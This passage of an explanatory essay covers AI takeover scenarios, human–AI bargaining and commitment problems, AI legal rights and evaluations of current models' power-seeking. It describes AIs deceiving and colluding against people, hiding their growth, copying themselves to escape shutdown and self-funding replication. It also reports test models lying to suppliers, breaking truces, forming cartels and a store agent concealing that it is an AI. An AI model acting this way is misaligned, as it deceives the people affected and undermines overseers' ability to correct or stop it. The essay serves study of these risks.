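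Sotala also lists reasons someone might deliberately set an AI free. Its owner might want a commercial advantage, trust its values, think it too weak to be dangerous, or believe that keeping it confined was wrong. Criminals might release an AI to cause harm, and a dying person might release one in the hope of a cure. An AI could also run a company in practice while officially remaining confined. If its advice had never been wrong, employees might not want to risk their jobs by ignoring it.

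*Tales of Takeover in CCF World* uses the European colonisation of America to explain why people might keep giving AIs authority after they saw the danger. A Native leader who was losing a civil war might offer the British a foothold in exchange for military help. The other side then needed help from the French. Everyone could see that Europeans were gaining control, but the Native leaders couldn't agree to stop inviting them in. The United States and China might each give AIs a little more authority to avoid losing to the other.

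*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could permanently lose control in this way without any AI seizing it. As AIs replace people, companies and states have less reason to care what people want, much like Binder's rulers who live on oil money. These changes can reinforce one another, because economic power affects politics and culture, which affect the economy. People might still vote and choose what to buy, but with less effect.

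An AI that wanted nothing beyond its current task could end up running a ministry because the minister's rivals had all started using AIs and the minister had to keep up. An AI that did want power might do best by being useful and cheap, since competition would push people to hand it more control.

It couldn't be sure of winning, though. People might give control to a different AI, require human approval for important decisions, or lose confidence in AIs after a visible failure. And a transfer of control isn't always a disaster. In the most hopeful of Alexander's stories, people hand nearly all intellectual work to AIs that really follow their wishes, and the AIs still listen to a human government that no longer understands how they keep the world safe.

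The handover might be quick by political standards. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* summarises a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson that AIs will take about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them. In his forecast, they become significantly superhuman within another year. Firms would have enough time to adopt AI advisers, but many governments would hold only one election in that period.

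### Seven takeover stories

People often compare seven of the stories researchers have written about how AIs might take over. The oldest, sometimes called "brain in a box", describes the kind of takeover that Bostrom and Yudkowsky made famous. Christiano wrote three, the AI researcher Andrew Critch wrote two, and Kokotajlo wrote one. In the table, a sudden jump means much faster progress than past trends would suggest.

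| Story | Sudden jump in ability? | How many AIs? | How power passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box | Yes | One | The AI rapidly improves itself and overpowers everyone |
| Flash economy | Yes, over several months | Several | AIs run whole industries and divide up the world |
| What failure looks like, part 1 | No | Many | People delegate more and more to AIs with badly chosen targets |
| Another failure story | No | Many | AIs control the reports and sensors that people rely on |
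| Production web | No | Many | AIs maximise output and use up things people need to live |
| What failure looks like, part 2 | No | Many | AIs behave well until a crisis, after which people can't regain control |
| Soft takeoff with one winner | No | One | One AI invests more in improving itself and pulls ahead |

In every row except the first, AIs have important jobs in the economy before people lose control. Companies and officials have already brought them into business and government, so they don't need to force their way in. In part 1 of *What failure looks like*, for instance, a police force might use an AI to reduce reported crime, and the AI might do this by making crimes harder to report. AIs would not take over on any particular day, and people might survive with much less influence than before.

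How much power an AI needs also varies between the stories. AIs that have to keep their figures looking good must be able to fool auditors, inspectors and anyone else who checks. The AIs in part 2 only need to stop people from taking back control. That might be easier, so the point of no return could come sooner.

Most stories about a slow takeoff are believable only if competition is strong. Small failures, such as a factory AI that colluded with its auditor to report revenue that didn't exist, would give people some warning. People would probably fix some of these problems and carry on if they thought stopping would put them behind their competitors.

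### Can one project pull ahead slowly?

The last row of the table is surprising because a slow takeoff should give rivals time to catch up. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that one project could still win. It starts from Christiano's expectation that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster.

Kokotajlo first asked how far ahead a country would have had to be in the past. He used the Elo rating system from chess, in which a player with a 400-point lead wins about 90 per cent of the time. He thought that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country was at least 400 points ahead of the entire world as it had been 30 years earlier. For example, the best warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and their replacements were obsolete about a decade later.

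If a 30-year lead was enough then, and progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of about 4 months to 3 years should be enough in a soft takeoff. Kokotajlo thought a leading AI company could plausibly have such a lead. It could use everything its rivals published while keeping its own discoveries secret, so it wouldn't need to discover more than the rest of the world combined. He gave at least a 30 per cent chance that a single project or AI would be able to take over, whether or not it did.

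He expected leaks to be a limited problem. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but didn't build its own atomic bomb until four years after the United States. He also thought investors would support a project that sold nothing for several years. His example was DeepMind, which was then losing its parent company about a billion dollars a year.

A secretive project's funding is easier to doubt. If AI makes the whole economy grow quickly, companies that sell their discoveries can reinvest the income, and an investor who was rich one year may be relatively poor a few years later. A secretive project might keep up if a government funded it, since tax revenue would grow with the economy. So an AI inside a project that refused to sell its discoveries would have particular reason to want allies in government.

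Kokotajlo himself described a more serious problem in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA means decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a company is 30 ideas ahead and its rivals gain 10 ideas a year, so they need three years to reach its present position. If progress everywhere becomes ten times faster, they gain 100 ideas a year and need less than four months. To keep a three-year lead, the company would have to be 300 ideas ahead.

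He compared two projects to cars accelerating onto a motorway. If the cars are identical and one starts three seconds earlier, the distance between them grows but the time gap stays at three seconds. If instead 90 per cent of the leading car's acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars equally, the distance grows slightly but the time gap shrinks a lot. Similarly, public discoveries push every project forward, so a leader that produces only a small share of new ideas loses most of its lead, measured in time.

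Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong. He still thought one company might win if it did about 30 per cent of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. Christiano agreed that a major country might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but doubted that a company could.

Kokotajlo replied that a company might take over its government without having to fight it, through lobbying, activism and perhaps some dirty tricks, all made more effective by its technology. He usually imagined that the company's AIs would already have taken over the company. In this version, the AIs need a smaller technical lead because they use political influence to gain control of a state that already has an army.

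### What money and government do in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* follows a similar plot. In the "race" ending, one of two, a misaligned AI takes over. A fictional company called OpenBrain has an AI that can do the work of its best programmers in March 2027, and by December it has one that is much better than any human at every intellectual task. Industry changes more slowly, so the AI becomes superintelligent while people still run the world.

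In September 2027, Agent-4 stays in its data centre and does most of what OpenBrain asks. If it keeps looking trustworthy, people will give it more responsibility and let it design the next model. Researchers find signs that it is working against them, but the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6 to 4 to keep using it.

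Agent-5, the successor, gains influence by giving very good advice. Within months it is advising senior officials, who come to rely on it as they might on a close friend, and it brokers favours between politicians. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that the plot would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. They think it might already be able to launch a coup at the end of 2027, but people could probably still shut it down, so it prefers to work through existing institutions.

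The AI mainly wants government to protect it from being shut down and to let it build. In 2028 it persuades the American military that China is developing terrifying weapons, while the Chinese AI makes the same argument about America in Beijing. The two AIs have secretly agreed to support each other against people. Both countries set up special economic zones where AIs plan production and ordinary regulations don't apply.

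Investors willingly put trillions of dollars into Agent-5's projects, including the factories, so it doesn't need a fortune of its own. High salaries attract people who have lost their jobs to AI. Agent-5 directs these workers through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses because it doesn't yet have enough robots. The zones also trade with the human economy, which lets them grow faster than they could alone.

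By the end of 2028 the zones are making a million robots a month, or 12 million a year. That is above the range Denain and Rivière thought plausible for humanoids even two years later. *AI 2027* doesn't limit its robots to humanoids, and it puts superintelligences in charge of the factories, but the build-up is still extremely fast.

In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs arrange a peace treaty and merge their interests in a single successor. The successor already has overwhelming power, but it waits because it no longer has a rival and waiting makes success more certain. In mid-2030, when robots have taken over most of the work and people have started to get in the way of further building, it kills nearly everyone. This happens about two and a half years after AI overtook people at every intellectual task.

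The story shows that an AI could rely heavily on money and government even in a fairly fast takeoff. It isn't strong evidence that an AI would do so, because its writers chose each step, and several could easily have gone differently. In their other ending, people stay in control. They also thought the progress they describe in 2027 could plausibly happen up to about five times faster or slower. If that year's progress took ten weeks, Agent-5 would have much less time to win officials' trust before it became superintelligent. If it took five years, more robots might exist when Agent-5 arrived, but Agent-5 would probably also have more rivals, and the researchers who distrusted Agent-4 would have had years to prove their case.

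## Would human threats and offers still influence it?

An AI that still needs people has to consider what they might do to it or for it, as Agent-5 does in *AI 2027*. People would therefore have some bargaining power during the transition. But the faster an AI's strength grows, the harder it is for the two sides to make a deal both will keep.

### What people could threaten or offer

Most of the things people control could serve as either a threat or an offer.

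| What people control | Threat | Offer | When it stops working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Cut it off | Guarantee a supply | The AI has its own power stations |
| Chips and repairs | Stop supplying them | Provide more computing power | The AI can make and repair its own hardware |
| Law | Refuse to recognise its contracts or property | Let it earn, own and sue | Courts can't enforce their rulings |
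| The AI's software | Delete or retrain it | Preserve it with its goals unchanged | The AI has copies that people can't reach |
| Armed force | Attack its data centres | Protect it from rivals | The AI can defend itself |

Some of these threats would take years to have much effect. *You are Underestimating The Likelihood That Convergent Instrumental Subgoals Lead to Aligned AGI*, an essay by someone who worked on Google's data-centre hardware, argues that an AI would want to keep people around to maintain its computers. One reader replied that a cluster of computers could run for a decade without maintenance if the AI kept many of its drives in reserve. Fans and disks usually fail before the chips, which are the hardest part to make.

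The essay also quotes an earlier reply from the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who thought the need for repairs was a good argument against suddenly killing people, but not against gradually replacing them with machines. An AI that expected a repair strike would have an extra reason to build repair robots.

People would also come to depend on the AI. If hospitals and banks ran on it, cutting off its electricity would hurt their patients and customers. The AI might then doubt that anyone would carry out a threat to do so.

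### What makes a threat or promise credible?

A threat works only if the AI believes that people can and will carry it out if it disobeys, and that it will be safe if it obeys. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that present law gives an AI no such assurance of safety, because it treats the AI as its developer's property. If the AI's goals match the developer's by 40 per cent, and a replacement's would match by 80 per cent, the developer has good reason to switch it off however well it behaves. An AI that already expects this has little to fear from further punishment.

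The threat also has to concern something the AI values. Bostrom notes that software can make exact duplicates of itself, so an AI may not care much about preserving any particular copy. It has more reason to protect its goals, because a future version with different goals wouldn't work towards the present ones. Retraining every copy might therefore be a much stronger threat than deleting one. By the same reasoning, a promise to store the AI safely would be worth little unless somebody was going to run it again with its goals unchanged.

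Promises are harder to make credible than threats, because whoever benefits first may then have no reason to do their part. Bostrom suggests that an AI could make its own promises credible by adopting keeping its word as a final goal, in a way others can check. It would then keep a promise even when it would gain more by breaking it. Two AIs that could commit themselves in this checkable way might make very reliable agreements with each other.

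To trust an AI's promise, people would have to read its goals well enough to know it wasn't faking. Even then, the promise might not bind a later model with different goals. People also can't rewrite their own motives and show an AI the result, so they would have to rely on courts, reputations and payments in advance to make their own promises credible.

Bostrom warns that without such a change, an AI that cooperated only because it benefited from doing so would stop as soon as it expected to gain more by destroying humanity.

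An invented example shows how trust affects whether an AI would accept an offer. Suppose a misaligned AI thinks staying quiet gives it a 10 per cent chance of getting everything it wants, an outcome it values at 100. People offer it something it values at 20 if it admits what its goals are. Once it has confessed, it can't force them to keep their word, so it should accept only if it thinks the chance that they will is more than 50 per cent. If they offer 40, the chance only has to be more than 25 per cent. But if the AI becomes stronger and its chance of success by staying quiet rises to 60 per cent, neither offer is large enough, even if it trusts people completely. People who want to make such deals should therefore make them early.

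### Why a deal can fail even when both sides want one

Political scientists have studied a similar problem between countries. War destroys things that both sides could have shared, so there should usually be a settlement that each prefers to fighting. James Fearon's *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995) gives two main reasons why rational leaders might still fail to reach one. They may have private information about their strength or determination and an incentive to lie about it. They may also face a *commitment problem*, in which a bargain fails because a party that will grow stronger can't bind itself to keep it.

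In 1914 German leaders feared that Russia was becoming too strong. Russia might have liked to promise that it would never use its new strength to endanger Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally. But Fearon argues that nobody could have enforced this promise, so it wasn't worth making. A declining country may start a war even if it doesn't expect an attack, because it fears the peace it would have to accept later. Similarly, people might shut down an AI even if it had no plans to kill anyone, because they didn't want to negotiate with it once it was stronger than they were.

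An example with invented figures shows how this could happen. People and an AI are dividing two years of economic output, worth 100 each year. If they fight now, the winner takes both years' output, and if they fight next year, the winner takes only the second year's. Fighting costs each side 10 whenever it happens. The AI would have a 30 per cent chance of winning now and a 90 per cent chance next year.

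If people attack now, they can expect

0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130

If they keep the peace, the AI could fight next year and expect 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80. It will therefore refuse to accept less than 80 that year, which leaves people at most 20. Even if the AI gives them everything this year, the most they can get from peace is

100 + 20 = 120

This is less than 130, so people attack. Yet both sides could have done better by splitting the two years' total so that people got 140 and the AI got 60, which is 10 more for each than it could expect from fighting now. The AI can't credibly promise to accept this split, because next year it will be able to demand more.

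Suppose instead that the AI's chance of winning next year is only 40 per cent. It can then insist on just 30 that year, so peace could give people as much as 100 + 70 = 170. The AI wouldn't accept that split, because it could expect 0.3 × 200 − 10 = 50 from fighting now. But any deal that gives people between 130 and 150 is at least as good for both sides as a fight. With these figures, a deal is possible as long as the AI's chance next year is no more than 80 per cent.

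Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, generalizes this: bargaining fails when the shift in power from one round to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what the two sides save by not fighting. In the first example, fighting now would give people 130 and the AI 50 out of a total of 200, so peace saves 20. But by next year the AI's expected payoff from fighting rises from 50 to 80, a shift of 30, which is more than the 20 saved.

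### Speed and the cost of fighting

An AI that grows more gradually might be able to keep the peace, even if it ends up just as strong. Suppose the same 200 units arrive over four half-years, and the AI's chance of winning rises by 20 percentage points each time. The two sides could then divide the output like this:

| Half-year | AI's chance of winning | People get | AI gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30% | 50 | 0 |
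| Second | 50% | 45 | 5 |
| Third | 70% | 25 | 25 |
| Fourth | 90% | 15 | 35 |

People get 135 in total, slightly more than the 130 they could expect from attacking at the start. The AI gets 65. At the beginning of each half-year, neither side can expect more from fighting than from continuing. The AI accepts getting nothing at first because it knows its share will grow.

Even if the AI gains power slowly, the deal can still fail. Suppose three years of output are at stake and the AI's chance of winning a conflict rises from 30 per cent in the first year to 60 per cent in the second and 90 per cent in the third. People could expect 200 from attacking at once and at most 190 from peace. A longer future gives them more to lose, so even fairly gradual growth in the AI's power could persuade them to strike early.

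What the AI would lose by fighting matters as well as how fast it grows. Suppose that, in the first example, the AI would lose 30 in any fight because it needs human workers to keep its power stations open. It could then insist on only 60 next year. People could get up to 140 from peace, so a deal becomes possible even though the AI's chance of winning still jumps to 90 per cent. An AI's dependence on human industry might help to keep the peace, because it makes victory less valuable. If factories became fully automated soon after the AI became superintelligent, this protection would disappear just as the AI's strength was growing fastest.

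### Why an AI might hide its growth

All these examples assume that both sides know how strong the AI will become. If people wrongly think its chance of winning next year will be 40 per cent, they might agree to take 70 this year, leaving the AI 30, and expect about the same split next year. Next year the AI reveals that its chance is really 90 per cent and insists on 80, for a total of 110. If people had known, they would have attacked, and the AI could have expected only 50. An AI that is growing quickly therefore has a strong reason to appear to be growing slowly.

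The AI may not want to seem too weak today, though, because people might then offer it very little. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at about even. Japan had much better intelligence and had kept its military improvements quiet. It wanted a compromise, but Russia saw no need to offer one. Fearon argues that Japan couldn't easily correct Russia's misjudgment, because Russia had no reason to believe mere claims of strength, and Japan would have made winning harder by explaining how it planned to win.

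An AI could have the same difficulty. To prove that it could break into a power grid, it might have to reveal the weakness it planned to use, which engineers would then fix.

Openly limiting its own strength might work better. Fearon points out that a rising country can have reason to give up some of its new power to prevent an attack. An AI might agree to run only in data centres that people could switch off, or let them inspect its plans for new hardware. This would help only if people could check that it had no other computers, and the AI would have to trust them not to switch it off as soon as it agreed.

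### Could legal rights keep the peace?

Salib and Goldstein propose changing the law so that humans and AIs both have more to gain from keeping their promises to each other. They would let AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harmed them. Companies already have these rights, although they aren't human and often want different things than their customers do.

In their model of the present situation, people and AIs each choose whether to attack the other. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If neither does, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and its victim gets nothing. Whatever the other does, each side does better by attacking, so both attack, even though both would be better off if neither did.

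A simple right not to be deleted probably wouldn't be enough. It would require people to give something up without directly getting anything in return, so an AI might expect them to abolish it later. It might also fail to change what either side wanted to do. In one version of the model, the right works only if people can give up more than 1,000 of their winnings and still have more than 3,000 left, which is possible with winnings of 5,000 but not 3,999.

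The two sides also couldn't rely on a contract not to destroy each other, because if one broke it, there might be no court left to hear the case. Salib and Goldstein therefore suggest many small contracts. For example, people could give an AI some computing power to use as it liked, and the AI could invent a vaccine in return. If either side cheated, a court could handle it as usual.

In the model, each of these trades gives both sides 3 units. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned just over 5,000 units, more than it could have gained by attacking. Neither side has to trust the other with everything at once.

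Some evidence suggests that trade has this effect between groups of people. Salib and Goldstein cite a randomised trial in which Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims also have less conflict between them today. In both cases, though, neither group was becoming vastly more intelligent than the other.

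The violent outcome also remains possible in the model even with contracts. An AI that expects people to attack still expects to get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading, and the same is true of people. So trade requires each side to believe that the other will trade. Salib and Goldstein think the law could help create this belief, because millions of people learn from it what to expect from one another.

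### Will the trading last?

The main difficulty is that an AI may not need human trading partners for long. Salib and Goldstein note that their peaceful result requires trade to have no fixed end date. If both sides knew which trade would be the last, each would gain far more by attacking at that point than the 3 units it would earn by trading. Expecting this, each would have reason to attack one trade earlier, and so on back to the first trade.

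The transition period probably has no end date that everyone knows in advance, but even an uncertain end can undermine peace. If each trade has a 0.1 per cent chance of being the last, the two sides can expect to make about 1,000 trades, worth 3,000 to each of them, while attacking is worth 5,000. For peace to pay better, the chance would have to be below 0.06 per cent per trade, or roughly 20 per cent per year if they traded once a day. These figures depend on the model's invented payoffs. This kind of peace would be unlikely to hold with an AI that expected its own robots to replace human workers within two years.

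Salib and Goldstein reply that trade could remain worthwhile long after AIs were better than people at everything. Their example is an AI that only wants to find prime numbers and never has enough chips. It could use some of its computing power to guide a repair robot, but it would then find fewer primes. It might prefer to have a person do the repairs in exchange for something like a vaccine that took it little effort to design. Economists call this *comparative advantage*. Leaving a job to someone who does it worse can be worthwhile if your own time or equipment is more valuable elsewhere.

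This works only if the worker doesn't use up whatever the AI most lacks. People need energy to live, but not AI chips. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would have a strong reason to seize the world's power supply and let people starve. An AI might also be short of chips at first, then short of electricity to run them once it had plenty.

Even where comparative advantage holds, it means only that trading with people is better for the AI than doing everything itself. The formal models of trade and taking suggest that a much stronger AI might do better still by forcing people to work. Salib and Goldstein direct their proposal mainly at "moderate-power" systems, for which an all-out fight would be risky. They accept that an AI strong enough to defeat humanity reliably may need nothing from people and have little reason to fear them.

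A fast takeoff would shorten the moderate stage and leave little time to pass the necessary laws. A parliament could hardly create a new kind of legal person in the few weeks before the AI stopped needing that status.

### When payment changes the balance

Some payments would make the AI more dangerous. Fearon describes a similar problem with territory. In 1939 the Soviet Union asked Finland for a few tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought he needed to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they feared he would use the islands to demand more. The two countries then fought a costly war that both had wanted to avoid.

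Powell examines a model in which countries bargain over land that helps them win wars. If each small piece of land changes the balance only slightly, they can keep making deals. Bargaining can break down over something like a mountain pass, which makes its new owner much stronger all at once. In Powell's version of the model, the jump in the chance of winning makes war certain only if it is fairly large. If fighting would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, the jump has to be at least 25 percentage points.

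This suggests that paying an AI in small amounts of computing power would be safer than giving it a fully automatic chip factory. The factory could sharply increase the AI's bargaining power, especially if the AI needed nothing else to become self-sufficient. But an AI that saved enough of these small payments might eventually buy the factory anyway.

Salib and Goldstein would withhold some rights for similar reasons. They think people would be less safe if AIs had a right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their activities private. These limits would be hard to combine with a general right to spend money, because an AI could buy unlimited computing power and use it to run more copies of itself. Governments that let AIs buy things would probably also need to control what they bought.

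### Would people keep their word?

An AI might reasonably worry that people would take back its rights once it had invented enough vaccines. Salib and Goldstein reply that people would then lose any vaccines it would have invented later. Yet governments have sometimes confiscated property even when this damaged the economy. The Portuguese Inquisition seized the assets of rich merchants it suspected of secretly practising Judaism. Foreign merchants couldn't recover the money they had lent to its victims, so they became reluctant to trade with Portugal.

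The model also treats humanity as one player, but the people who break a promise might not be the ones who suffer for it. If a company deletes a misaligned AI and replaces it with a more obedient one, the company gets the extra profit, but everyone is in danger if the AI fights back. So an AI might fear its owner even if it trusts most people.

Taxes could also threaten its property. Salib and Goldstein don't take a firm position on whether AIs should have political rights, but they note that foreign companies and immigrants can enforce contracts in countries where they can't vote, and that governments rarely tax them so heavily that their property becomes worthless. Still, an AI with a large fortune and no vote would have good reason to care who set the tax rate. Giving AIs economic rights could therefore make them more interested in politics, even if the law kept them out of office.

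### Threats against a rival's AI

Governments might also threaten each other's AI projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a country will sabotage a rival's project before it produces an AI that could dominate the country or escape control. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction that discouraged nuclear war, and think it already describes the position of the major powers.

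A country could begin by spying, then secretly interfere with the AI's training. If that failed, it could openly attack the computers or their power supply, and eventually bomb the data centre. The project would be hard to protect. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and saboteurs could still get in through its software or its staff.

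They recommend that governments manage this balance deliberately, by agreeing in advance on how each side would respond to different kinds of AI project and by building large data centres far from cities. Countries could also use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, perhaps by an AI that reported whether a site was following the rules without revealing the site's secrets. Inspections would help spare data centres that only ran ordinary consumer services.

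If this worked, it would give people more time. A government that expected sabotage might not try to race ahead, and its AI would stay dependent on human industry for longer. But the same threats could start a war. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's two explanations to countries racing to build superintelligence and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war, mainly because of the commitment problem. A country about to have superintelligence can't easily make a believable promise not to use it against its rivals.

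The need for secrecy also makes these threats less reliable. A country that proved it could sabotage a rival's computers would help the rival fix the weakness. Japan faced much the same difficulty in 1904. If the country kept its method secret, the rival might not believe the threat. Nuclear threats are easier to prove, because a country can test one weapon in public without making the next one useless.

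If an AI could become superintelligent within days, a rival that waited for clear evidence might be too late, so it would have reason to attack on suspicion. A takeoff lasting years would leave time for inspections and for arguments about their findings, but it would also give leaders many more chances to mistake an ordinary project for a dangerous one.

Even if sabotage deterred governments, it wouldn't necessarily deter a misaligned AI. An AI that expected an attack on its data centre would have reason to copy itself elsewhere, perhaps to several countries. It might also try to persuade each government that the other was about to strike, as the AIs do in *AI 2027*. Frightened officials would then have their own reason to build the AI more data centres and protect them with an army.

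## How well can present AI systems gain money and influence?

An AI that depended on people for years could use that time to gain power only if it had the skills to do so. It might seek money, computers, human workers, automated factories or influence over public opinion. Hacking, secrecy, new technology, cooperation between its copies and the ability to threaten destruction could all help. Researchers have tested present AI systems in several of these areas by having them run shops, copy themselves, argue with strangers and read emails about their own replacement.

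Such tests can show that an AI has an ability, such as persuading a stranger to give to charity. They can also show a tendency to do things nobody told it to do when it has a reason and an opportunity. An AI engaged in a sustained pursuit of power would go much further and keep gathering money or influence for months, across unrelated tasks, for purposes of its own. A model that blackmails a manager in one test may have no such purposes.

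### Running a shop

In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic had its AI model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office, working with Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents. The first shopkeeper, based on Claude Sonnet 3.7, lost money. Staff talked it into selling them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and at one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

The second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. The business opened machines in New York and London, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Better tools helped, as did a rule requiring the AI to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Anthropic also appointed a second AI as chief executive to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but this chief executive approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every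 one it refused.

The AI shopkeeper was still easy to fool. During a vote on what to call the chief executive, one employee claimed, with no evidence, that a whole part of the company supported his side. The AI believed him and soon announced that a member of staff named Mihir had been elected to run the business. The people overseeing the project had to take control back from Mihir. Anthropic suspects that many such mistakes happened because Claude was trained to be helpful and so ran the shop like a friend who wants to be nice.

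Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* were harder on the system when Anthropic let them test it. It started with $1,000 and ended in financial ruin after ordering, as Futurism reports, a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. To build a fortune over several years, an AI would have to be much better at keeping what it earned.

Simulations allow longer tests. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a simulation by Andon Labs in which an AI runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year. The AI chooses stock, sets prices and bargains with suppliers, some of them hostile. It also has to deal with late or missing deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Its score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs.

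AI scores on a vending test have risen quickly. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into an average of just over $8,000. By August, Claude Opus 5 had set a record of $11,182, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). But Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000, more than five times as much.

### What the models did to win

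Andon Labs also runs a competitive version, in which each AI is told to make more money than its rivals. Opus 5 told suppliers about competing offers that didn't exist. It also broke 11 truces with other AIs, compared with two for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. The Japanese site TechFeed reports that Opus 5 abandoned one agreement with Kimi K3 and kept quiet about it for a week. Opus 5 also started wholesaling without being told to, and offered rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices.

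These tactics didn't make Opus 5 the richest. TechFeed gives final balances of about $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $7,000 for Opus 5. GPT-5.6 Sol won even though it paid customers $655 in refunds, while Opus 5 paid only $8.54 over six runs.

Behaviour has varied widely between models. In May 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reported that Claude Opus 4.8 joined fewer price cartels than earlier models and showed none of their deception, though it made less money. The tactics returned in June with Claude Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that the model planned to become a competitor's wholesale supplier so that it could dictate his prices, which it described as "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". In Andon Labs' other business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

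Nobody told the model to control anyone's supplies, so its doing so shows a real tendency to seek power over rivals and looks like a clear case of an instrumental goal. But the model pursued money because its instructions told it to. In the competitive test, it could email a complaint to management, but the only reply was an automatic message that the report "may or may not be acted upon". A person playing a board game with those rules might lie too.

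It is unclear whether the models treat the test as a game. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, argues that nobody has shown that AIs can tell a simulation from a real business as reliably as people can tell a video game from real life. Days before Andon Labs published its results, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 deceived people less often than Anthropic's other recent models. The two findings could both be right, since Anthropic used different tests.

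### A shop with real rent

Andon Labs has also had AIs run physical vending machines. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) records seven machines with total sales of more than $14,000 by the summer of 2025. The AIs could pay the company a fee to restock the shelves, which is a small example of an AI using money to get human labour.

In April 2026 the company opened a shop in San Francisco. As Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes, it signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card. Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), a Polish report on the shop. Luna wrote the job advertisements, interviewed candidates and chose two shop assistants, who earn $22 to $24 an hour.

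Luna also found painters online, gave them instructions by phone, paid them and left a review. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian article based on Bloomberg's reporting, adds that Luna didn't always tell job candidates they were talking to an AI. When one candidate mentioned that Luna's camera seemed to be off, Luna replied that it was an AI and had no face.

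An AI with money can already get people to do physical work, even people who don't at first know who is hiring them. It has been much worse at earning the money back. Luna ordered 1,000 disposable toilet-seat covers for the staff toilet, then put them on sale in the shop. Its staff scheduling mistakes closed the business for several days. Luna calculated that it needed about $500 a day in sales to break even, but by September the $100,000 had fallen to $60,000, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

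The clerk on duty told a reporter that it was almost as if he ran the shop alongside "an AI that has a checklist". He sometimes ignores its instructions. Luna keeps asking him to pick up a built-in electrical cover, which it mistakes for a loose coaster in photographs of the floor. He still called it a decent manager because it is flexible when people need time off.

One shop is weak evidence about AI in general, and stronger models than Sonnet 4.6 already exist. Retail may also suit the model poorly, since it can't see items such as coasters properly. AI systems earn far more by writing software and answering questions for paying customers. But their developers collect that income, so it doesn't show that an AI could build up money of its own.

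### Could an AI pay for its own computers?

An AI that had escaped from its developer would have to pay for its own computing. The essay *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* treats the ability to do this as one of the main factors in whether such an AI could spread. It supposes a suitable chip costs $1 an hour to rent. If an AI can reliably earn more than that, it can pay for copies of itself, which can earn money for further copies.

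Small differences in income would then matter enormously. Suppose that each copy earns $1.20 an hour, pays $1 in rent, and needs $100 to set up another copy. It can afford one after 500 hours, or about three weeks. If every copy does the same, there will be more than 100,000 within a year. If each copy earns only 90 cents an hour, the first one runs out of money and there is never a second. (These are invented figures, and the essay expects the number of copies to level off at some point.)

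By this measure, the best vending-machine result is close to breaking even. Opus 5 gained about $10,700 over a simulated year, or $1.22 an hour. But a large model needs several powerful chips at once, so it would probably still not earn enough to pay for them. Luna is much further from breaking even, because its shop's revenue was far below the cost of running the AI, even before rent and wages.

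Renting a computer also takes more than money. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, published RepliBench, a set of tests for self-replication. Its 20 kinds of task cover getting resources, copying a model's files, and setting up copies that keep running. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best of the five models tested. It had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 kinds of task, and on the hardest versions of nine.

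The models had trouble passing the identity checks that banks and cloud-computing companies use, and setting up lasting copies of themselves. The Institute concluded that the models were not yet a credible threat. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is now an old model, so the results are a better guide to which steps are difficult than to what current AIs can do. A more intelligent AI would not automatically have identity documents, so it might need a human accomplice or a forged document to pass the checks.

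In 2024, METR found no decisive barrier to large numbers of rogue AIs paying for their own chips, provided that they became good enough to compete with human criminals for the money from fraud. Criminal income would suit an AI that couldn't sign contracts, but it would also give the police a reason to look for the AI.

### Breaking into computers

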